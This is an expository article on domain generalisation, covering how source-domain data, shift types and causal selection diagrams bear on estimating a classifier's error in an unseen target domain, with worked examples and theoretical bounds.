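# Domain generalisation as a causal problem: estimating a classifier's risk in a target domain from source-domain data

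## What is a classifier's risk in a target domain?

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that deals with predictors for settings where nobody has collected data yet. For example, a hospital group might train a classifier on scans from five clinics and use it in a sixth, or a bank might fit a credit model to last year's applicants and apply it to next year's. They would like to know how often the classifier will be wrong in the new setting before they use it there, but they only have data from the old settings.

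*Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, who wanted software to sort the cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier trained on earlier patients did not generalise to new ones, and collecting fresh training data from every new patient was impractical. The survey also cites a computer vision result from Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier for people in photographs reached 99.6% accuracy on the image collection that had supplied its training data, but 11.8% on a different collection. This is an old and extreme case, but a smaller drop is the usual concern when a classifier is applied in a new domain.

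### Domain, loss and risk

A domain is a setting with its own joint distribution P(X, Y) over features X and a label Y. The features are the classifier's input, such as an image, a list of blood values or the entries on a loan form, and the label is what it has to predict. Source domains supply labelled data and have distributions P1, P2 and so on. The target domain is where the classifier will be used, and its distribution is P*.

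A loss function L(y, ŷ) puts a number on the cost of predicting ŷ when the truth is y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one. The target risk of a classifier h, in the definition that Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use, is its expected loss in the target domain:

R*(h) = E[L(Y, h(X))], where (X, Y) follows P*.

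With 0-1 loss, the target risk is the error rate, P*(Y ≠ h(X)). The source risks R1(h) and R2(h) are the expected loss under P1 and P2. Other losses make sense where some mistakes are more serious than others. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, define a loss with a parameter α between 0 and 1, which assigns 1/α to a false alarm and 1/(1 − α) to a missed positive. At α = 0.9, the loss is 10 for a missed positive and about 1.1 for a false alarm, which might suit a screening test.

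The risk R*(h) is defined for one particular target domain, but benchmarks usually report a classifier's average or worst performance across domains held out from training, as Zhou and colleagues describe. A clinic cannot determine or bound its own error rate from an average over other clinics.

Even the source risk is out of reach in practice, because nobody knows P1 exactly. What a developer has is n labelled test cases, and the average loss on them, R̂1(h), serves as an estimate. The distance from that estimate to the target risk splits into two parts:

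R*(h) − R̂1(h) = [R1(h) − R̂1(h)] + [R*(h) − R1(h)].

The term R1(h) − R̂1(h) is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of test cases grows. If the true source error is 1%, an estimate from 10,000 test cases has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and an estimate from a million has a standard error of 0.01. These figures assume fresh test cases, but Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that developers often reuse a test set over many rounds of development, which leaks information from it into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic.

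The term R*(h) − R1(h) is the difference in risk between the domains, and it does not depend on n. A team with a million source scans can therefore estimate the source risk very precisely and still be wrong about the target risk. Jalaldoust and colleagues similarly note that when source data and causal assumptions together do not determine the target risk, a larger source sample does not remove that uncertainty.

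### What data there are

How far anyone can estimate the difference between domains depends on what the target has supplied.

| Setting | Data at hand | What they reveal about the target without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled source data | Nothing directly |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data, unlabelled target data | The distribution of the features, P*(x) |
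| Adaptation with some target labels | Labelled source data, a few labelled target cases | R*(h) itself, up to sampling error |

A small random sample of labelled target cases is enough for a useful estimate of a classifier's target risk. If the classifier errs on 10 of 100 such cases, its target error is about 10%, with a standard error of three percentage points, and the estimate requires no theory of how the domains relate. But the labels are hard to get. Castro and colleagues note that the data a medical system receives after deployment do not come with verified diagnoses, so its performance is hard or impossible to assess even then.

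The field uses these names fairly consistently. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) likewise reserves "domain generalisation" for training without target samples, and uses "domain adaptation" when target samples are available, typically with few or no labels. Other settings fall between the two, including one described by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim in which the distribution of some target variables is available. For example, a hospital might know the ages of its future patients from a census but nothing else about them.

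Domain generalisation is the hardest of these settings and the one that matters before a launch. It provides no target data, so an assumption has to take their place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that one must assume some statistical regularity holds in both the training domains and the test domain, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume.

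### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). The standard names for differences between domains depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of patients under fifty and on 20% of older ones. In a source clinic where four patients in five are under fifty, its error rate is 8%. In a target clinic where only 30% are, it is 15.5%, although the classifier does exactly as well as before within each age group. The target risk under covariate shift is

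R*(h) = Σ_x P*(x) Σ_y P1(y | x) L(y, h(x)),

so the source supplies everything except P*(x), and unlabelled target data would supply that. The formula needs source data for every kind of case that turns up in the target. A clinic that treats children gets no help from a source that has only adults.

Researchers can disagree about whether a real difference between domains counts as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations among the causes of such shift. Patient populations seem to belong on that list, but scanners are more doubtful. Castro and colleagues put scanners in a separate category, acquisition shift, because a new scanner changes how anatomy appears in an image. A faint grey patch may indicate a lesion on one scanner and nothing on another, in which case P(y | x) differs between them.

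Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The usual example is a disease whose frequency varies over time or between regions, which *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) calls "prevalence shift". Suppose a test flags 95% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. Where half the patients are ill, its error rate is 12.5%, and a person with a positive result has an 83% probability of being ill. Where 5% are ill, the error rate is about 19%, and the probability of illness after a positive result is 20%. P(y | x) therefore differs greatly between the two places even though P(x | y) is the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that label shift does not guarantee that P(y | x) stays the same.

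The relation between features and label can also change, which is usually called concept shift. Two hospitals may grade the same image differently because they follow different grading scales. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change of loan policy or of the wider economy as the common example. The same paper gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, in which an old model that rates people by income slowly fails. This is covariate shift only if a given income still goes with the same chance of repayment. If prices rise along with wages, a borrower on the same salary is poorer than before, and the example becomes one of concept shift, though the incomes alone would look the same in both cases.

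### Mechanisms and causal diagrams

The usual explanation for why P(y | x) would stay fixed while P(x) changes is causal. Castro and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for a biopsy. Her rule for turning scans into referrals comes from guidelines and training, and does not depend on how common each kind of scan is, so P(referral | scan) stays the same when her mix of patients changes.

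The argument depends on the direction of causation between the image and the label. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is an effect of the image, since editing the image would change the verdict. A biopsy result, however, reflects the cancer that causes the lesion's appearance, so a classifier that predicts the result from the image is predicting a cause from its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) drew this distinction and argued that it is relevant to covariate shift, among other problems.

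A structural causal model (SCM) makes this precise. It consists of observed variables, unobserved variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and some of the unobserved variables. No variable can be a direct or indirect cause of itself. A variable's mechanism is its function together with the distribution of that function's unobserved inputs. An SCM for covariate shift is X ← f_X(U_X) and Y ← f_Y(X, U_Y), where U_X and U_Y are independent and only the mechanism of X differs between the domains.

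Jalaldoust and colleagues use a larger model to show how differently classifiers can travel. All its variables are 0 or 1. There are ten causes C_1, …, C_10, a label Y, and two further features W and Z. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ; applied to all ten causes it gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and parity(C) is a convenient name for the result. The mechanisms use these functions:

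- C_j ← U_Cj, for each j from 1 to 10
- Y ← U_YW ⊕ parity(C)
- W ← U_YW ⊕ U_W
- Z ← Y if U_Z = 1, and Z ← W if U_Z = 0

The unobserved variables are independent coin flips with these probabilities of coming up 1:

| Unobserved variable | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| each U_Cj | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| U_YW | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| U_W | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| U_Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

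For example, Y could be a disease, the C_j its risk factors, W a second condition that shares a hidden cause with the disease, and Z a laboratory test that reflects the disease nine times in ten and the second condition otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because no real disease follows a parity rule. The mechanisms of C and W differ between the domains, while those of Y and Z are the same in every domain.

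The causal diagram of an SCM has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Here, each C_j has an arrow to Y, and Y and W each have an arrow to Z. The functions of Y and W both use U_YW, so it is a confounder (an unobserved common cause), which the diagram shows as a two-headed arrow Y ↔ W. Selection diagrams, a later refinement, add marks for the mechanisms that may differ between domains.

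An intervention replaces the mechanism of one variable, for instance with a constant, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Suppose someone in source 1 forces W to be 1. This has no effect on Y, because W does not occur in Y's equation, and the probability that U_YW = 1 stays at 0.2. W can still help predict Y, because merely observing that W = 1 raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.96, which almost determines Y for anyone who also knows the ten causes.

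The diagram also shows which variables must be independent. One follows every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks it:

- In a chain A → B → D or a fork A ← B → D, the path is open until one conditions on B, that is, until one holds B at a known value.
- In a collider A → B ← D, the path is blocked until one conditions on B or on one of its effects.

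Two variables are independent given the variables conditioned on if every path between them is blocked. Two paths connect the causes C to W: C → Y ↔ W, which has a collider at Y, and C → Y → Z ← W, which has a collider at Z. Both are blocked, so C and W are independent, as the equations confirm. Conditioning on Y opens the first path and makes C and W dependent, because someone who knows Y and all ten causes can work out U_YW and use it to make a good guess at W.

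C and Z are independent given Y and W together. Conditioning on Y blocks the chain C → Y → Z but opens the path C → Y ↔ W → Z, which conditioning on W then blocks. This independence also agrees with the equations, since Z depends only on Y, W and its own coin.

The absence of an open path implies independence, but an open path does not guarantee dependence. In the target domain, U_W is a fair coin, which makes W independent of U_YW, so Y ↔ W creates no association there.

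The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on which features we record. If we record only C, the domains differ by covariate shift, because Y agrees with parity(C) 80% of the time in all three. If we also record W, they differ by concept shift, because among cases with W = 1, Y disagrees with parity(C) 96% of the time in source 1 and 20% of the time in the target. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), which studies prediction from both causes and effects of the label, describes covariate shift as an untestable assumption that itself contains causal assumptions.

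### Three classifiers and their errors

Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers on this model, and the equations give the error of each.

The classifier h1(c, w) = w ⊕ parity(c) uses the causes and W. Substituting the equation for W gives U_YW ⊕ U_W ⊕ parity(C), which is Y ⊕ U_W. So h1 is wrong exactly when U_W = 1.

The classifier h2(c) = parity(c) uses only the causes. It differs from Y exactly when U_YW = 1, which has probability 0.2 in every domain.

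The classifier h3(z) = z outputs the value of Z. It is wrong only when U_Z = 0, which makes Z a copy of W, and W differs from Y. The term U_YW cancels between W and Y, so they differ exactly when U_W ⊕ parity(C) = 1. If each cause is 1 with probability p, the parity is odd with probability (1 − (1 − 2p)^10)/2, which is 44.6% in source 1 and within 0.01 percentage points of 50% in source 2 and the target. With U_W included, the probability that W and Y differ is 44.7% in source 1 and 50% in source 2 and the target. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.1, the probability that U_Z = 0, gives the last row of the table.

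| Classifier | Features | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | causes and W | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| h2 | causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| h3 | Z only | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

These values follow from the equations. The table in the paper has 1, 4 and 49% for h1 and 3, 5 and 4% for h3, though Jalaldoust and colleagues give 1, 2 and 50% for h1 in their slides on the same example.

h1 has a much lower error than h2 in both source domains, so a developer who trained on one and tested on the other would not notice a problem. In either source, h1 is the best possible rule given C and W, because W is an almost perfect copy of the hidden U_YW. In the target, W is useless as a copy of U_YW, and h1 does no better than random guessing. The best rule given C and W there is h2, which ignores W.

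Someone who thinks causally might have chosen h2 from the start. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) states the intuition behind that choice, which is that causal mechanisms should be invariant, and so should a classifier that learns them. The error of h2 is the same in every domain, but an invariant error need not be small. Here it is 20%, because the causes carry no information about U_YW.

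The classifier h3 has the lowest target error, although it uses none of the label's causes. It relies on an effect of the label, which a search for causal predictors would discard. Its error stays low because the mechanism of Z is the same in all three domains and W interferes only one time in ten. These errors are for a single target domain with known coin probabilities, and finding how high each could be in other possible targets takes a separate calculation. A developer with only the two source columns would see that h3 has a higher error than h1 in both. To prefer h3, the developer would need a reason from outside the data, such as knowing that the mechanism of W may change and that of Z will not.

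## Why does error in the source domains not settle error in the target?

In the running example, h1 did well in both source domains but no better than guessing in the target. Source data give information about P1 and P2, but without an assumption connecting the target distribution P* to them, P* can be any distribution.

### Two targets for the same source data

Suppose X records whether a scan shows a grey patch and Y whether the patient has a lesion. The classifier h(x) = x reports a lesion whenever there is a patch. A hospital group has tested it in a source clinic and will next use it in a clinic that may be like target A or like target B:

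| | Scans with a patch | Lesion, given a patch | Lesion, given no patch | Error of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Target A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Target B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Target B has a faulty scanner that produces patches at random, so a patch there is no evidence of a lesion. Both targets are compatible with the source data, so the group cannot tell whether to expect an error of 10% or 50%, however many source scans it collects. Unlabelled scans from the new clinic would not help either, because half would show a patch in either case.

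The same construction works for any classifier h and any error rate r between 0 and 1. The target's features can have any distribution. If the label differs from h(X) with probability r, the target risk under 0-1 loss is exactly r. Data and assumptions *identify* a quantity if they leave only one possible value for it. Source data alone do not identify R*(h), because they are consistent with every error rate from 0% to 100%.

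The common expectation that a new clinic will not be arbitrarily different from the old ones is also an assumption. To estimate the classifier's error there from this assumption, a developer has to specify how much the clinic may differ and in what respect.

### Splitting the gap

Let e(x) be the probability that h is wrong on a case with features x, written e1(x) in the source and e*(x) in the target. The gap between target and source risk is then the sum of two terms:

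R*(h) − R1(h) = Σ_x (P*(x) − P1(x)) e1(x) + Σ_x P*(x) (e*(x) − e1(x)).

The sum with P*(x) − P1(x) is the case-mix term, which measures the effect of having different proportions of easy and hard cases in the two domains. The sum with e*(x) − e1(x) is the labelling term, which is zero if the label depends on the features in the same way in both domains. As long as every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source, unlabelled target data are enough to estimate P*(x) and hence the case-mix term, but not the labelling term, because e*(x) depends on the target's labels.

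The diagnostic test from the discussion of label shift shows how much this matters. In the source clinic, where half the patients are ill, a classifier that follows the test has an error of 12.5%: it is wrong about 17.4% of flagged patients and 5.9% of the others. Now suppose that a new clinic sends only its test results, without diagnoses, and that the share of flagged patients is 23.75%, down from 57.5% in the source. This could be covariate shift or label shift:

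| | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 23.75% | 23.75% |
| Patients ill | 24.1% | 5% |
| Case-mix term | −3.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Labelling term | 0 | +10.6 points |
| Target error | 8.6% | 19.25% |

A team that saw only the test results would find fewer flagged patients. The classifier is wrong most often on those patients, so the team would expect its error to fall. Under label shift, the error rises by half. The term that can be estimated from unlabelled data can therefore have the opposite sign to the whole gap between source and target error.

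### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general condition for identifying target accuracy. When we know the source distribution P1(x, y) and the target's feature distribution P*(x) exactly, and place no restriction on the classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if these distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, determine P*(y | x) uniquely.

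If P*(y | x) is known, we can compute the error of any classifier. If the available data are consistent with two different versions of P*(y | x), we can construct a classifier that predicts 0 wherever version one gives label 1 a higher probability than version two does, and 1 wherever version one gives it a lower probability. This classifier has a strictly higher error under version one, so the available data cannot determine its error.

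Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift on a feature that follows a mixture of two normal distributions. Their claim that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier is too strong. The difference between the two errors has one sign for a classifier that always predicts 1 and the opposite sign for one that always predicts 0, so some threshold in between has the same error under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds, because a method that works only for such thresholds is not a general method.

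The theorem covers all classifiers at once, so it does not rule out knowing the risk of one classifier with only partial knowledge of P*(y | x). To know the risk of a given h, a developer needs only the average of e*(x) over the target, and an assumption may fix that average while leaving much of P*(y | x) undetermined. In the running example, h2 ignores W and has an error of 20% however the mechanism of W changes, although P*(y | c, w) changes with that mechanism.

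Some methods predict accuracy from unlabelled data, and they often do well. Garg and colleagues propose one called Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses the confidence score that a classifier attaches to each prediction. If the source error is 8%, one finds the score below which 8% of source cases fall, and the predicted target error is the share of target cases below that same score. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the estimate depends on the target only through P*(x), so for the diagnostic test it would be the same in both versions of the new clinic and wrong in at least one of them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts.

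### Covariate shift is not enough

One might hope to avoid all this by assuming covariate shift, which makes P*(y | x) equal to P1(y | x). Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that for learning this assumption is much weaker than it looks. In their setting a learner receives a finite labelled sample from the source and a finite unlabelled sample from the target, and has to output a classifier whose target error is close to the best in some class H. A class here is a set of classifiers, such as all linear ones. They consider three assumptions:

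- covariate shift
- similar feature distributions, as measured by a distance that depends on H
- a small λ, where λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves

Their two theorems show that covariate shift combined with only a small λ, or with only similar feature distributions, does not suffice. With covariate shift and a small λ, learning can fail if, on some region of the feature space, the classifiers have more than two distinct positive sets and these are nested inside one another, as with thresholds on a line. With covariate shift and similar feature distributions, it can fail if the VC dimension of H (the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. In both cases there are a source and a target feature distribution such that, for every learner and all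 sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner an error of at least 50%, no better than guessing, with probability at least one half.

The idea behind the proofs can be shown with 2,000 points on a line, numbered from left to right. The source contains the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains the even-numbered ones. H consists of thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right. The two domains look almost the same, because the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one in a thousand. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no point occurs in both domains. The even points could therefore all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner's samples give no information about which. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its errors on these two possible targets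 add up to 100%. The samples can't be used to estimate its target error either, because a classifier with 3% error under one labelling has 97% error under the other.

Real domains overlap, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues reply that one can give a tiny probability to each missing point without changing the result. They add that realistic problems have far more possible inputs than cases, so the same input rarely turns up in both samples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the required sample size grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under covariate shift and when some classifier in a known, very simple class predicts the target perfectly.

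*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a lower bound on the number of cases needed. Suppose the source gives each input at least half the probability that the target does, and the known class has VC dimension 1. For some such class, no algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2, if the source and target samples together have fewer than √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N) cases, where N is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, N is 2^100, so with ε = δ = 0.1 the bound is about 870 trillion cases. The difficulty here is sample size, because covariate shift with full overlap identifies the target risk in principle. Ben-David notes that further assuming that similar inputs tend to have similar labels would reduce the number of cases.

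The usual way to use unlabelled target data under covariate shift is reweighting, which means training with more weight on source cases that resemble target cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two targets to show that this can either reduce or increase error. The source features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The features of both targets lie between 0.9 and 1. A threshold classifier trained without reweighting puts the cut-off at 0.7 and predicts 0 for the whole target, while one trained with reweighting predicts 1. Reweighting therefore reduces the error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. Covariate shift fails in the second case, but this can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

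### Bounds from the distance between domains

If source data do not determine the target risk, perhaps they can at least bound it once we know how far apart the domains are. The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An error is an event, namely that h(X) differs from Y, so for 0-1 loss

R*(h) ≤ R1(h) + TV(P1, P*).

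This bound holds for every classifier, but computing it requires the joint distribution of features and labels in the target, which is enough to compute the target risk directly.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from a bound on target error that separates features from labels. It adds two terms to the source error: the L1 distance between the feature distributions, which is twice their total variation, and the average difference between P1(Y = 1 | x) and P*(Y = 1 | x). These correspond to the case-mix term and the labelling term. They point out that finite samples of arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate the L1 distance accurately, and that the distance includes differences unrelated to the classifier's errors. For example, if software can tell which of two scanners took an image 99% of the time, the total variation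 between the scanners' images is at least 0.98, even if the only difference is a logo in the corner.

Their main theorem replaces this distance with one that depends on the class H:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, for every h in H.

R_S and R_T are the source and target risks. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and ½ d_HΔH is the largest difference between their source and target disagreement rates over all such pairs. As before, λ is the lowest combined error.

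The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this lowest combined error. If h is wrong on a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½ d_HΔH. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

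Labelled source data supply R_S(h). Unlabelled data from both domains supply an estimate of d_HΔH, through a classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases. The theorem includes a large allowance for sampling error in that estimate. For a class of VC dimension 10 at 95% confidence, the allowance is 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each domain, and seven with a million from each. Finding the best such classifier is also intractable for most classes. An imperfect search underestimates the distance, so the resulting number may not be a bound.

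λ is harder, because it contains a target error and nobody can measure it without target labels. In the example with odd and even points the source error is zero and the distance is tiny, and λ is 100% if the even points have label 1. So the theorem is correct there, but the term that matters is the one that the developer cannot see. If h itself has the lowest combined error, λ equals R_S(h) + R_T(h), and the theorem bounds the target risk by something that includes the target risk. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues are open about this and write that without stronger assumptions their bounds have to be relative to a benchmark predictor. In domain generalisation the position is worse still, since there are no unlabelled target data to measure d_HΔH with.

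Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound on how far the target risk of a classifier trained on n1 source cases exceeds the best target risk. One term of the bound shrinks as n1 grows, but the terms for the difference in labelling and the total variation between the domains do not.

Many methods are designed to reduce the distance by learning features whose distribution is the same in every domain, but this can raise λ. Suppose half the patients in each domain are ill, and a learned feature equals 1 only for ill patients in the source and only for healthy patients in the target. The feature has the same distribution in both domains, but a classifier that predicts illness when it equals 1 has a source error of zero and a target error of 100%. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* makes the same point with a counterexample in which the distribution of the features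 within each class changes between domains.

Recent bounds use other distances but have the same gap. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, split the shift by label instead of by feature. Their bound adds two terms to the risk on a mixture of source domains. One multiplies the change in each class's frequency by the source risk within that class. The other depends on the Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions within each class. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound requires the loss to be bounded and to change no faster than a fixed rate as the features change.

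In the label-shift version of the new clinic, where the true error is 19.25%, the four bounds have these values:

| Bound | What it needs from the target | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Joint distribution of features and labels | 57.5% |
| L1 distance plus labelling difference | Feature distribution and P*(y given x) | 99% |
| H-delta-H distance plus λ | Unlabelled features, and labels for λ | 78% |
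| Class frequencies plus movement within classes | Class frequencies, and features within each class | 23.75% |

The last bound does well because this is a pure label shift, so the distribution of features within each class has not changed. A hospital that did not know this would need labelled target data to find out.

Yeom and colleagues replace the Wasserstein distance with a computable quantity, the sum of a training loss, a measure of scatter within the source domains, and the diameter of the feature space. But the Wasserstein distance can never exceed that diameter, since no probability has to move farther than the greatest distance between two points. The sum is therefore never a tighter bound than the diameter alone, which requires no data. It gives no information about the error in a new clinic, though it may still be a reasonable guide to training.

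Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that distances between domains can yield vacuous guarantees when a shift is large but structured. In the running example, the error of h2 is 20% in every domain, although the distribution of the ten causes changes a great deal. A total variation bound penalises h2 for that whole change.

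### Domains drawn at random

A different approach treats the source domains and the target as independent random draws from a large population of domains, like people sampled for a survey. The 2011 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott took this approach with blood samples from different patients, and *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) used its methods to derive guarantees for learned features.

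Let R̄(h) be the expected risk of h in a randomly drawn domain. If h is fixed beforehand, its error rates in k source domains are k independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R̄(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, their average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

of R̄(h) with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this gives:

| Source domains | Margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
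| 738 | 0.05 |

With five hospitals and an average error of 10%, the guarantee is that the mean error over all hospitals is below 71%. The margin depends only on the number of hospitals, so it doesn't change with more patients per hospital and is valid even if each hospital supplies a single labelled case. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how much hospitals differ, and the margin could be narrower if we knew that they differ little. But five hospitals are poor evidence for that, because if one hospital in ten is unlike the rest, five random draws miss all such hospitals 59% of the time.

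R̄(h) is also an average, while a clinic wants to know its own error rate. If domains are sampled at random, the probability that a new domain's risk is higher than the risks in all k source domains is at most 1/(k + 1). Getting this bound down to 5% takes 19 source domains. With two, as in the running example, the bound is one in three, and it doesn't limit how much higher the risk may be.

These figures are for a classifier that was not fitted to the source domains. If a developer chooses h because it does well in those domains, its average error there underestimates its average error in new ones, and the number of domains needed depends on how rich the class of classifiers is. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies this number using the domain shattering dimension, which is like the VC dimension but counts domains instead of cases. *Rural Readiness* (2026)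 derives a similar guarantee for a new domain when a classifier does well on most of the observed ones, and claims to need fewer samples.

The number of cases per domain matters again for learning. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a number of domains and a number of cases per domain that together suffice for any population of domains. Its argument requires the estimates in all domains to be accurate at once, so each domain must supply more cases as the number of domains grows. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that, under its conditions, the number of cases per domain cannot be arbitrarily small even with infinitely many domains. It also cites work by Zheng and Teng in which a few training domains are enough if they differ sufficiently from one another. This cannot be true of every population, because a few draws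 can easily miss a rare type of domain.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) adds an unlabelled sample from the target to the source data and assumes that a domain's feature distribution carries information about how its labels arise. Its method's error approaches the best possible as the number of domains and the number of samples in each grow. But if the population of domains contains both versions of the new clinic above, even the best possible predictor cannot distinguish them without labels, because both have the same share of flagged patients even though the flag relates to illness differently in each.

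The main doubt is whether the domains are drawn at random. Hospitals that share their data tend to be large and well equipped, so a small rural clinic is not a random draw from among them. Next year's loan applicants are not a random draw from past years either. Most data sets have so few domains that a departure from random sampling would be hard to detect, so this assumption also has to be based on knowledge of how the domains arose.

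### Leave-one-domain-out testing

Developers usually test for domain shift by leaving out one source domain at a time. With five hospitals, they train on four and measure the error in the fifth, holding out each hospital in turn, then average the five results. Yeom and colleagues call this a natural and widely adopted framework, with the held-out domain as a proxy for the unseen target.

If hospitals are random draws from a population, the average error across the five held-out hospitals is an unbiased estimate of the expected error in a new hospital for a classifier trained on four. The group would normally use a classifier trained on all five, so the average does not quite estimate that classifier's error. The Hoeffding margin does not carry over directly, because the five classifiers share most of their training data and each hospital is used for both training and testing. If the group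 tries twenty training methods and keeps the one with the lowest average error, that average is biased downward. If hospitals are not random draws, the procedure measures performance in those five hospitals but does not estimate it in a sixth.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. If the error rises from 5% to 30% when one hospital is left out, the group learns that its classifier depends on something that varies between hospitals. A good result shows only that the classifier tolerates the differences among the sources. In the running example, holding out either source domain tests h1 against a change of only one percentage point in how often W differs from the hidden confounder, so h1 passes easily.

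## When do causal assumptions fix the target risk?

Source data alone are compatible with any target risk, so a developer who wants a single figure has to assume something about how the target relates to the sources. In the causal approach, the developer states for each variable whether the process that produces it is the same in the target as in a given source. Enough of these statements may leave only one possible value for the target risk, even without target data.

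### Discrepancy sets and selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, introduced a notation for these statements called the selection diagram. It is the causal diagram of the two domains with an added node S, which has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between them. With several sources, each source i has its own discrepancy set Δi, which *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) defines as the variables whose mechanisms may differ between that source and the target. A node Si has an arrow into each variable in Δi.

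A variable belongs in Δi if its function or the distribution of its unobserved inputs may differ. In the running example with ten causes, Δ1 and Δ2 both contain C_1 to C_10 and W. The nodes S1 and S2 have arrows into those eleven variables and none into Y or Z.

If no S node has an arrow into Y, the diagram assumes that the mechanism of Y is the same across domains. An arrow from S1 into W allows the mechanism of W to differ by any amount, from no change to a complete reversal. Adding such arrows therefore weakens the assumptions. A diagram with one into every variable assumes no shared mechanism, and Pearl and Bareinboim point out that nothing can then be transferred between domains.

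### From a shared mechanism to a shared distribution

A developer can estimate a conditional distribution from data, but cannot estimate a mechanism directly because some of the mechanism's inputs are unobserved. A mechanism shared across domains sometimes implies a shared conditional distribution.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show this in their slides on a chain W → Y → Z. Suppose W records whether a patient smokes, Y whether the patient has a lung disease, and Z the result of a test for it. The target clinic uses a different test, so the only arrow from S goes into Z. Let u be a value of the unobserved input U_Y, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

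P*(y | w) = Σ_u P*(u | w) · 1[f_Y(w, u) = y]

= Σ_u P*(u) · 1[f_Y(w, u) = y]

= Σ_u P1(u) · 1[f_Y(w, u) = y]

= P1(y | w).

The function f_Y is the same in both domains because S has no arrow into Y. Replacing P*(u | w) with P*(u) requires that no confounder connects W and Y, which makes U_Y independent of W. Replacing P*(u) with P1(u) again relies on S having no arrow into Y. The last line applies the same reasoning to the source, in reverse.

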